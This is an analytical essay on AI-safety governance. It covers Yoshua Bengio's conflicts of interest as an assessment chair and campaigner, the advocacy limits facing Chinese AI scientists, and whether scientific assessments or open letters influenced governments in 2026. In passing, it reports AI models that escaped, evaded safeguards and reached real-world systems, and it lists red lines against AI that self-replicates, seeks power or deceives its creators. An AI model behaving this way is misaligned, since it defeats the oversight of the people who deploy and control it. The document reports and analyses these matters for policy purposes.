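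When a campaigner chairs two assessments, the assessments can also look more independent of each other than they are. Bengio led two that warn of an "evidence dilemma", and people from Mila worked on both. A minister may count this as two separate groups of experts reaching the same conclusion. The conclusion may still be right, but their agreement is weaker confirmation of it than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

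### The contract and the grant

Bengio's opponents could start by attacking his organisations' funding. Kahl recounts that in April 2025 the British government announced it would give Mila a £720,000 contract without competition. The first reason it gave was "the unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair ...". Kahl accepts that this was practical, since the Safety Report needed researchers who answered to its chair and Mila could employ them. Officials also prepared the conflicts assessment that the law requires. In the House of Lords, a peer asked for it to be published in full or in summary, but the minister answered that the law required only confirmation that an assessment had taken place.

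Kahl's other example is the Alignment Project, a British fund for research on making AI behave as intended. Bengio joined its advisory board in July 2025, and the fund later supported a project he leads at LawZero. In October 2026 a question in the Lords asked about the board's role, its members' interests and any recusals, and the size of LawZero's award. Kahl's account of the answer is as follows:

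| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What was the award? | Up to £697,756 over 21 months, paid to LawZero and not to Bengio |
| Does the board choose projects? | It has "no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions" |
| What interests did members declare, and did anyone step aside? | No answer |

The UK AI Security Institute, which runs the fund, says it received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, including LawZero's, after assessments by expert reviewers and a moderation board. This supports the minister's statement that the advisers didn't pick the winners, but it doesn't show whether they had helped shape the fund's priorities beforehand, which was Kahl's remaining question. The fund published its first call for proposals on the day it announced its advisory board, so any influence the advisers had on that call must have come earlier.

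Kahl stresses that the government's silence about declarations doesn't mean there were none. "These are questions for the institution, not allegations against the scientist," he writes. He thinks each institution checks its own contract, grant or appointment, and that none has to show how an expert's roles affect one another. In another example, the fund's backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, whose advisory group Bengio chairs, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products he warns about. Critics could use the list to argue that he is too close to governments or companies, but it isn't proof of either.

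LawZero has since received far more money. A week before the Security Council speech, Canada and Germany awarded it CAN$300 million, according to an AFP report in The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero is developing what the UK AI Security Institute calls a "safe-by-design AI system", and Bengio asked the Council for international agreements to support AI that is safe by design. He told the Council he was working on such AI but didn't name LawZero. He probably founded LawZero because he already believed in the approach, but a company executive in the same position would have a clear interest to declare.

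### Rules for a chair

The IPCC distinguishes between bias and conflict of interest. Bengio's signatures on open letters show a strong opinion, which a panel can balance with members who disagree. LawZero gives him a professional interest, which is a better reason for recusal. He could withdraw from discussions and drafting whenever the Panel assessed safe-by-design AI or compared it with rival methods. According to Kahl, the UN assessed candidates' declared interests before nominating them and agreed on recusal where necessary, but the Panel's July report doesn't mention any such agreement. Publishing any such agreement would let readers check what it covers.

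Recusal would be a poor way to handle Bengio's opinions. If he had to step aside whenever the Panel discussed loss of control, it would lose one of its leading experts on a main subject. Ressa couldn't be a neutral substitute on red lines, because she has signed the call for them too.

Under a cooling-off rule, a chair would stop campaigning for the whole term and perhaps for some months before and after it. The ozone assessor Robert Watson more or less did this voluntarily. Bengio would have to stop campaigning until 2029, a long time in AI. A rule requiring a year without campaigning before the appointment would also have excluded him in November 2023. Of the two scientists who shared his Turing Award, Geoffrey Hinton had signed the extinction statement and Yann LeCun worked for Meta. A ban covering only the weeks around each publication would be less restrictive. It would have postponed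 the Security Council speech, which came soon after the Panel's brief on the same escaped models. But if the Panel published briefs often, the ban could become nearly permanent.

The Panel could instead choose a spokesperson who doesn't campaign. Bengio would help lead the scientific work, and one of the 38 members who aren't co-chairs would present it to governments and the press. This seems the best of the three rules, because it separates the Panel's public statements from his without losing his expertise. But reporters would rather interview Bengio, so the spokesperson might get little attention.

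None of these rules would stop a host government from inviting Bengio to speak and introducing him as the Panel's co-chair. He could ask the government to use his university title, and he could begin by saying that the Panel has not endorsed his proposals. Rajendra Pachauri's attempt to separate his views as a human being from his views as IPCC chair suggests that some listeners would miss the distinction. But the disclaimer would take only ten seconds, and officials who wanted to use the Panel's findings without supporting a licensing law could quote it.

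## How far Chinese AI scientists can advocate

Bengio started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and two Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. All four have since called for limits on advanced AI. But Yao and Zhang work in China, where the Communist Party controls the press and tolerates little organised pressure on its policies. Foreign readers therefore have to guess how much Beijing approves of the joint statements.

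### Advice in private

Some Chinese scientists reach their government by sitting on expert committees. In 2019 the science ministry made Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chair of a national committee on AI governance. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls him an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Scholars also write reports that circulate only among officials. A few brief the leaders in person, as the AI expert Zheng Nanning did for the Politburo in April 2025.

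Others work in institutes close to ministries. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by IAPS, an American think tank, identifies several government-linked institutes whose work resembles that of the British and American safety institutes.

Advising leaders in private and pressing them in public are different acts in China. If a scientist tells the Politburo that AI might escape human control, its members can act on the warning, ignore it or later present it as their own idea. If he collected signatures for the same warning, he would imply that the leaders had missed something, and he would be organising people outside the party. Soviet scientists at Pugwash similarly had little freedom to criticise but good access to their leaders.

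A scientist can sometimes give the same warning in both settings. In July 2025, three months after his briefing, Zheng told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that humans might lose control of AI that improves itself. *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety group Concordia AI, reports the speech. But he described a danger and did not tell the government what to do about it.

### Five joint statements

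IDAIS is a form of Track II diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks between well-connected people from rival states. Each meeting has ended with a statement. The table shows the number of signatories based in mainland China, using the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| Meeting | Main requests | Signatories based in China |
|---|---|---|
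| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety | 4 of about 20 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on AI systems with certain dangerous abilities | 13 of 24 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, research on verification | About a third of some 30 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety tests, verifiable red lines, AI that is safe by design | 15 of 32 |
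| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks | Yao and Zhang, among others |

The Beijing statement has the most specific red lines. Its signatories wanted to prohibit AI systems that can:

- copy or improve themselves autonomously
- seek power
- deceive their creators
- enable people to build weapons of mass destruction
- enable cyberattacks

The next day they presented the list to senior Chinese officials. The organisers, IDAIS, say the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this did not commit them to anything.

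In Venice the scientists asked developers to show "domestic authorities" that their systems would not cross these lines, according to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. A Chinese company would therefore answer to Beijing and not to foreign inspectors, which any government protective of its sovereignty would prefer. But the signatories added that states would eventually need to go further.

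They went somewhat further in Shanghai, where they called for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Two of the signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which ChinaTalk's *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?* describes as quasi-governmental. They are unlikely to have signed if they expected CAICT to object.

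The London statement is mostly about criminals and terrorists. It warns that people with very few resources will have some state-level hacking abilities within a year. The scientists asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They thought delays particularly important for open-weight models, which developers can't recall once people have downloaded them. China has more to lose from this request than from the earlier ones, because its companies make the best open-weight models.

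Tsinghua put the whole London statement on its website in both languages, under the title *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Chinese readers got the same message as foreigners on the points that matter, including the legal compact, the delays for open models and the warning about losing control of AI. The Chinese version is slightly gloomier in one place, where some damage that is "now likely" in the English is hard to avoid in the Chinese. Near the end, the English mentions trillions of dollars and millions of lives, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, which looks like a translator's slip.

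### What four scientists have signed and said

Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua and China's only Turing Award winner, has signed all five IDAIS statements and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu and now also at Tsinghua, signed at least four of the IDAIS statements. Zhang also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction, as did Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

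Zeng signed the first three IDAIS statements and served on the UN advisory body that proposed the UN Panel. Xue Lan signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Neither seems to have made the bolder demands only abroad, since the Beijing and Shanghai meetings produced some of the strongest statements.

Some requests may still be more modest when made in China. At Ditchley, Yao, Zhang and Zeng asked developers to devote a third of their research budgets to safety. A speaker at a Shanghai event described in *Concordia AI holds the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum* suggested 10% of research and development. One speech is weak evidence, but a Chinese company could accept the smaller figure much more easily.

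The clearest case of public pressure on Beijing came in July 2024, when Yao and Zhang urged China to set up its own AI safety institute and join the growing international network. Their criticism was polite and concerned an omission. Rival governments already had such institutes, and the party was already moving in the direction Yao and Zhang urged. That summer, its leadership called for "oversight systems" for AI safety, according to ChinaTalk.

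Publicly attacking something Beijing is already doing, such as its military use of AI, would be far riskier. There seems to be no public record of any of these four doing so. Outsiders can't tell whether they are silent because they agree with Beijing's policies, are afraid to oppose them, or are arguing against them in internal reports instead.

### Signing Western letters

Anyone could sign the 2023 pause letter online, so the number of Chinese signatories is weak evidence of what Beijing permits. The letter was also awkward for Chinese scientists to sign. Chinese labs had not yet matched GPT-4, so a pause on anything more powerful would have stopped American companies first, and a Chinese signatory would have seemed to be asking a rival to stop.

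Yao and Zhang both signed the superintelligence statement of October 2025, as The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reports. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, also lists as a signatory an AI executive named Peng Zhang, presumably the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The statement is the boldest that Yao and Zhang are known to have signed, because it calls for a prohibition and was written by an American campaign group with no Chinese officials nearby. But it isn't addressed to any government, and the prohibition would apply to American companies too.

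Signing doesn't appear to have hurt either man. Eight months later, in June 2026, the university still described Yao as dean of two of its schools and proudly reported that he and Zhang had signed again (*Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). But both men are among the most famous computer scientists in China, and a junior lecturer couldn't assume the same treatment. The Shanghai statement also has younger Chinese signatories, but they signed alongside their seniors at a meeting with Chinese hosts.

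*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), the October letter on containment, had different signatories, mostly academics in computer security and AI. Only one of the first hundred in alphabetical order, Haixin Duan of Tsinghua, works in China. The full share is probably higher, because common Chinese surnames such as Wang and Zhang come later in the alphabet. Still, Riehl counted nearly 70 Canadians among the 420 signatories. One possible reason for the difference is fear. Another is that such letters circulate among the organisers' friends and colleagues, most of whom were in the West.

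### Organisations to speak through

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) emerged around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It gave Yao and Zhang part of what they had asked for, but China also had a diplomatic reason to create it. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains that other countries had left China out of their network of safety institutes. The association offered China a way to join international discussions of AI safety.

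It is a coalition of existing institutes. An early description, Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, calls it a loose network without a secretariat. Its leading figures include Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. They say the government supports it, which the Carnegie Endowment finds credible, although its exact relationship to the government is unclear.

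The association both advises the government and represents China abroad. Its members can warn about AI at prominent events, and at its 2025 session in Shanghai the head of a state-affiliated think tank spoke about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But members can't easily criticise China while representing it abroad.

Concordia AI is freer to advocate because it represents nobody officially. It holds forums where Chinese and foreign researchers meet, and tells English-speaking readers what Chinese experts are saying. It also helped the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory publish test results and a plan for managing the risks of advanced models. It can explain Chinese views to foreigners and foreign methods to Chinese labs, but it needs the trust of both, so it has good reason to avoid campaigning against either.

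The newest body is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Tanner and colleagues report that twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Chinese officials describe the organization as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

That emphasis suits many governments. In written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to put building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A Chinese scientist could probably use the new organisation to argue for sharing safety tests with poorer countries, but it looks like a poor place to argue for slowing down AI development.

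### What a signature tells other governments

Chinese signatures on a joint statement at least show that the government doesn't object, as did the signatures from socialist countries on Pauling's petition. At best, such a statement also shows foreigners what China might accept in a treaty. A Financial Times story reposted by Today in the Markets describes officials' presence at the Beijing dialogue as a sign of tacit endorsement.

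Official documents give this reading some support. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes China's main AI standards body as writing that AI's self-accelerating development "may exceed human anticipation and control". The same body listed disobedience and deception by AI models as risks, and these are close to two of the Beijing red lines. In 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. MIRI is an American research institute that wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence, so it has a motive to find China willing, but the quotations are official statements.

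On the sceptical reading, Beijing allows these statements because it gives up nothing by doing so, since no Chinese project has to stop. In the London statement, China appears only alongside the United States, as a country with a particular responsibility to coordinate, and nobody asks Beijing to act first.

Chinese companies' behaviour supports the sceptics. Several promised safety measures at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, including Zhipu AI, whose founder signed the Beijing red lines. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none had kept the promises, though it calls compliance elsewhere patchy too. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, did not join a second round of Chinese commitments in 2025.

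Chinese scientists' signatures on a vague appeal can be weak evidence of what Beijing would accept, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a diplomat thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing would accept a treaty. If it would, there is a 90% chance that officials would let scientists sign the appeal. If it wouldn't, there might still be an 80% chance, because the appeal is harmless. Seeing the signatures should then raise the diplomat's estimate only to about 53%.

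A burdensome demand gives her stronger evidence. If officials would tolerate it six times out of ten in the first case and twice in the second, her estimate should rise to 75%. By this reasoning, the London statement, with its demand for legally binding delays for open models, is better evidence than anything IDAIS published before it. But officials can tolerate a demand without agreeing to it. The hopeful reading seems right about what Chinese scientists are allowed to say, while the sceptical one seems right about what Beijing has committed to so far.

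### Do Western campaigns help?

A campaign in the West can give Chinese scientists useful material. When an official asks why China should worry about losing control of AI, an adviser can point out that over a thousand employees of American AI companies are worried too. The adviser wouldn't need an internal report, because *超千名全球AI从业者联名请求美政府支持国际合作，建立AI“刹车”机制* (吕, 2026) 
summarized the request briefly and neutrally for Chinese readers the day after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared.

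Foreign scientists can also speak bluntly at events in China. At the 2025 Shanghai conference, Hinton warned about AI taking over. Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* reported both his speech and the IDAIS statement he had just signed. A Chinese colleague who agreed with him could let him take the risk of saying so publicly.

But a campaign for a pause can also make safety look like an American interest. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to the UN Panel's figures. A global pause today would preserve that gap, so a Chinese scientist who endorsed one could appear to want China to stay behind.

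If he signed something like *Pacing the Frontier*, he would also be lobbying a foreign government. A commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026), took the signatories' fears seriously but noted that regulation would also raise the cost of entry and protect the leading companies. Like Information Age, it overstated the signatories' demand, in a heading about pressing the pause button.

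Western campaigners could reduce the danger to Chinese colleagues by addressing all governments equally and by asking for measures that don't lock in the current ranking of countries in AI, such as shared incident reports. They might also avoid pressing individual Chinese scientists to sign public statements. A scientist who declines may still be making the same argument privately to an official, and publicity could make that harder.

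### Is an assessment safer to join?

Joining an assessment is probably the safest public role for a Chinese scientist, since governments set up the assessments and their reports make no recommendations. Yao and Zhang are senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. The two Chinese members of the UN Panel have closer ties to industry and policy. The United Nations' *Panel Members* describes Jian Wang as the founder of Alibaba Cloud and director of Zhejiang Lab. It says Haitao Song, who heads an AI institute in Shanghai, connects technical innovation with "high-level policy-making".

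A jointly written report protects its authors. Wang and Song might hesitate to say on their own that Chinese companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, but as Panel members they helped publish a report that says this about companies in general. If an official in Beijing complained, either could answer that 40 people wrote the report and that nobody had to endorse every sentence.

Other Chinese scholars also used the report to make their own demands. The Fudan University centre that had welcomed the report argued in *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) that companies' own safety tests are "far from enough" and that open models need stronger safeguards. Both points apply to Chinese developers, though the commentary doesn't single them out.

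Because of this protection, foreigners learn little about what Wang or Song thinks. The Panel hasn't tested their independence very hard, because it isn't allowed to discuss military AI and its findings on the concentration of computing power are more awkward for Washington than for Beijing. A thematic brief on government surveillance, for example, would put the two men in a much harder position.

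## Have assessments or campaigns moved governments more?

The Chinese government lets its scientists join assessments and sign some appeals, but this doesn't show that they influence its policy. Scientists in other countries can speak more freely, but it is still hard to tell whether anything they wrote led their governments to act.

September 2026 shows how hard it is to separate the influence of assessments from that of campaigns. On the 16th, American campaign groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards. On the 21st, the UN Panel published its brief on OpenAI's escaped models, and 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, called for control of the most advanced AI. Two days later, Bengio and the heads of three AI companies briefed the Security Council. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that the executives "pleaded" for controls. Xi Jinping then visited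 Washington, with AI on the agenda. All of this followed the break-in at Hugging Face. A government that tightened its rules in October could have been responding to assessors, campaigners, companies, a rival state or the break-in.

The 22 leaders also gave mixed reasons in the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They mentioned AI systems that had got round safeguards and into real-world systems, as well as warnings from "leading scientists and executives", but didn't say which mattered more.

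It helps to separate three grades of influence, because each needs different evidence:

- **Being cited.** Officials name a report or a warning in a law, declaration or speech. The document itself is enough to prove it. But officials also cite scientists to justify what they had already decided.
- **Setting the agenda.** Officials take up a subject, a category or a phrase that they would otherwise have left out. Borrowed wording or a participant's account can support this. Timing alone can't, since an accident may have raised the same subject.
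- **Changing a decision.** A government does something it would not otherwise have done. Proving this requires knowing what it had planned before, from drafts, minutes or someone who was in the room.

Evidence for the last of these usually takes decades to emerge, and historians still disagree about the ozone treaty. Public documents also leave out private advice, so they understate the influence of people like the Chinese scientists who brief their leaders.

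### What governments took from the assessments

The Safety Report has had its clearest influence on how lawmakers sort risks. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 policy discussion whose participants spoke anonymously. According to participants, the public reporting rules in California's law SB 53 cover four categories of risk and draw on both the Safety Report and the state's own report about advanced AI. They also noted that the Safety Report's three headings (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) now appear in Chinese AI law and guide work on tracking those risks.

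If that is right, officials in Sacramento and Beijing have both used the same assessment, as defenders of neutral assessment hoped. The success is still modest, because two governments can both classify deepfakes as misuse and then treat them quite differently. California might also have chosen much the same categories based on its own report. The claim about China is hard to check because the participants are anonymous and the summary doesn't identify the law.

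The UN Panel's best result so far came at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica (2026). The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, and governments had ranked building their own AI capacity first. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the Panel's report had given the UN "a narrative and diagnostic" that covered safety and security as well as capacity. This is decent evidence that the Panel set an agenda, because governments had arrived with a different priority.

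Others found the talks in Geneva abstract. The Panel writes for the Dialogue, which has a mandate to meet only once more. Panel members serve for three years, so their terms could continue after the Dialogue has ended.

When leaders and companies met in Paris on 9 November, they gave the assessors less credit. Their *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists earlier work that prepared the way, including the G7's Hiroshima process, the company commitments made in Seoul, the Security Council meeting and the 22 leaders' appeal. The signatories thank researchers in general but name neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel.

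Guterres often cites the Panel, as would be expected since he proposed its members. On 24 November he told the Security Council that it gives all countries the same evidence (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). A day earlier, at a summit in Barbados, he had used a new Panel brief to argue that countries should test AI in their own languages. But when he called there for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, he cited technological outages, cyberattacks and alarms raised by developers. At least in this account, he used the Panel's work to support the less contentious of his two requests.

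### The American vote

The United States voted against appointing the Panel's members in February 2026, before the Panel had written anything. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel a "significant overreach" by the UN, according to Newsday. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent" way. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* adds that she wanted the UN to stick to its core missions and not "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

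Most of these objections would apply to any UN panel on AI, so more neutral wording could not have answered them. But the UN could have answered the complaint about selection by publishing more about how it chose 40 people from over 2,600. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it thought the Russian member's links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank, might create a conflict of interest.

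Like Washington, the progressive American news site Common Dreams treated the Panel as a campaigner before it had started work. During the Delhi AI summit that month, the site reported that the Panel "is calling for a global AI governance framework", but the Panel's members first met in March.

Neutrality helped the Panel somewhat in the vote. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted for it. They would probably not have agreed so easily on a body with the power to license AI models.

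The United States did not back the 2026 Safety Report either, even though the UN doesn't run the report and it is meant to make no recommendations. Bengio said the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It isn't clear whether officials disliked the content or were withdrawing from international agreements in general. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January.

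### What governments did after the letters

No AI company paused after the 2023 pause letter, and no government imposed a moratorium. Companies went on to train models far more powerful than GPT-4. But world leaders met at Bletchley Park eight months later, and further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and Delhi. The campaigners' letters may have led to these summits, but ChatGPT had already brought AI to politicians' attention, so the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

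The red lines campaign's signatories wanted an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026, but by early December there was none. On 23 November Guterres was still asking governments to begin discussing a risk framework and to develop it within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the Paris signatories had set no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, the French nonprofit that helped organise the red lines call, complained that the Paris declaration lacked enforcement power. The closest thing to a red line in any of these texts is the 22 leaders' idea of an institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", though the leaders named no thresholds.

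*Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from AI company employees, left a clearer trace. Whoever drafted the 22 leaders' appeal had very probably read it. The employees wrote that "industry, government, and society at large" might need "the option to buy time", as quoted in ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Eight weeks later, the leaders wrote, "To realise AI's potential, industry, governments and society must act now." The employees' sentence begins with the same four words about AI's potential, and both texts go on to mention "emerging risks" or "these risks" and the need to "strengthen oversight".

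The drafters kept the sentence but changed "the option to buy time" to "must act now". The leaders asked for mandatory testing, common standards and incident reports, but not for tools to slow AI down. The Paris signatories then cited the leaders' appeal as part of their groundwork. In Paris, developers promised to be able to shut down their own models, including by pausing them during training. The employees had wanted a way for companies and countries to slow down together, not just for each company to be able to stop its own models.

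The employees had addressed the US government. OpenAI and Anthropic replied warmly within a day, and OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by Washington. But on September 29th President Donald Trump promised that he would "never stifle" AI, which he expected to outdo the industrial revolution.

That day Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Some of them were already taking these steps, which the accord says could later become law. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

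Campaigners had asked for the opposite two weeks earlier, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others told senators in a letter that voluntary transparency would fall short without binding federal standards (ARI, 2026). They based their case on the summer's incidents and on whistleblowers, and cited neither assessment. The White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. Campaigners may have contributed to those fears, but so may the hacking incidents and the data centres that people in both parties oppose in their own towns.

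The one agreement between the two leading rivals, the United States and China, came during Xi's visit, when they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as the start of a dialogue on AI. Many scientists have called for incident reporting, but none of these accounts attributes the agreement to a letter or an assessment. Trump sounded reluctant, saying, "I didn’t want to do anything, because we’re leading."

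About 400 scientists published their letter on containment on 13 October. Reuters reported it alongside two official positions that could be mistaken for replies but came a few days earlier. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had said that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. The Trump administration had lifted its block on American labs giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models.

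In their letter, the scientists asked for an international body with a registry of incidents. A month later in Paris, governments and companies agreed to share information about serious incidents and to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This overlaps with the request, but the Paris signatories didn't mention the letter, and the 22 leaders had already asked for shared incident reports in September.

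### Three statements in November

In late November, Guterres, Andy Burnham and the leaders of OpenAI all used language that campaigners would recognise. In Barbados, Guterres said the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". He had called for "responsible pacing" in September, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). The employees had used the word "pacing" in their title, but Sam Altman was also using it by then, so Guterres could have picked it up from either. At the Security Council in November, Guterres also compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. Bengio had made the same comparisons there two months earlier, but they are common enough that Guterres needn't have got them from him. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor may not share his interest in the framework.

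Burnham, the British prime minister, has taken up the campaigners' subject. On 30 November he called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement from his office, he warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, much as the employees had warned in July. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident reports and independent checks. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) had already reported, after the Paris meeting, that London wanted to take international AI norms to the G20. In September a parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill, but Burnham has not yet made a law and, according to Business Quarter, indicated that international principles should come first.

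On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reports that their suggested yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki had also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but he didn't need an open letter to reach his own chief executive, and the letter may only have made public what people at OpenAI already thought. The proposal therefore doesn't show that the letter moved the company more than the government it was written for.

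### The two records

| Grade | Assessments | Campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Being cited | Guterres cites the UN Panel; California's reporting rules draw on the Safety Report | 22 leaders cite warnings by scientists and executives |
| Setting the agenda | Risk categories in Chinese law; safety and security at the Geneva dialogue | A near-copy of a sentence from *Pacing the Frontier* in the leaders' appeal |
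| Changing a decision | None documented; California's choice of categories is the best candidate | None documented; no pause, no enforceable red lines, no US effort to build pacing tools |

Assessors have had more influence on the details of laws, while campaigners have had more on what heads of government say in public. Lawmakers could use the Safety Report's categories with little change. Leaders who repeated the campaigners' language mostly left out their demands. Judged by government decisions, neither group has achieved much, and the US government, whose decision matters most, rejected both.

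The incidents probably moved governments more than assessments or campaigns did. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action over the OpenAI agents in August. The leaders' appeal in September began its case with similar events. Nobel laureates and former heads of state backed the red lines and superintelligence campaigns of autumn 2025, but those campaigns had no comparable accident to cite, and heads of government made no similar appeal within two months. This is only one comparison, and AI had also become much more capable by 2026.

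Even so, an accident doesn't determine how a government should respond. LeCun saw the same events as engineering failures. Officials needed someone to explain why a break-in at one company called for international standards, and by the summer of 2026 both the assessors and the campaigners had explanations ready. A congresswoman quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) asked how many more "engineers and scientists" at AI companies would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the companies. She cited people rather than a report, which may be one advantage campaigners have with politicians.

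### Did campaigners create the demand for assessments?

If campaigners frightened governments into commissioning assessments, they deserve some credit for what the assessors achieved. This plausibly happened with the Safety Report, which governments asked for at Bletchley within months of the pause letter and the extinction statement. Their declaration emphasised risks at the "frontier" of AI, including problems of control, which had been the letter writers' main concern. Britain then chose Bengio, who had signed both the letter and the statement, to lead the report. But governments that knew little about a fast-moving technology had good reason to want a report on it even without the campaigns.

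The case that campaigns moved governments is weaker for the UN Panel, which a UN advisory board had recommended in 2024. At least one board member, Zeng Yi, had signed the extinction statement. But many governments wanted the Panel for reasons that had little to do with extinction. At the vote in February, China's delegate asked the Panel's members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran's wanted impartial scientific guidance for developing countries. Poorer countries would have needed both even without the open letters.

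Campaigners also use assessors' work. In September the Future of Life Institute began its account of the UN's week with the Panel's warning that safeguards were "unravelling", a word that came from the press release. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, then demanded licences, criminal liability for executives and a halt to the most dangerous kinds of AI development.
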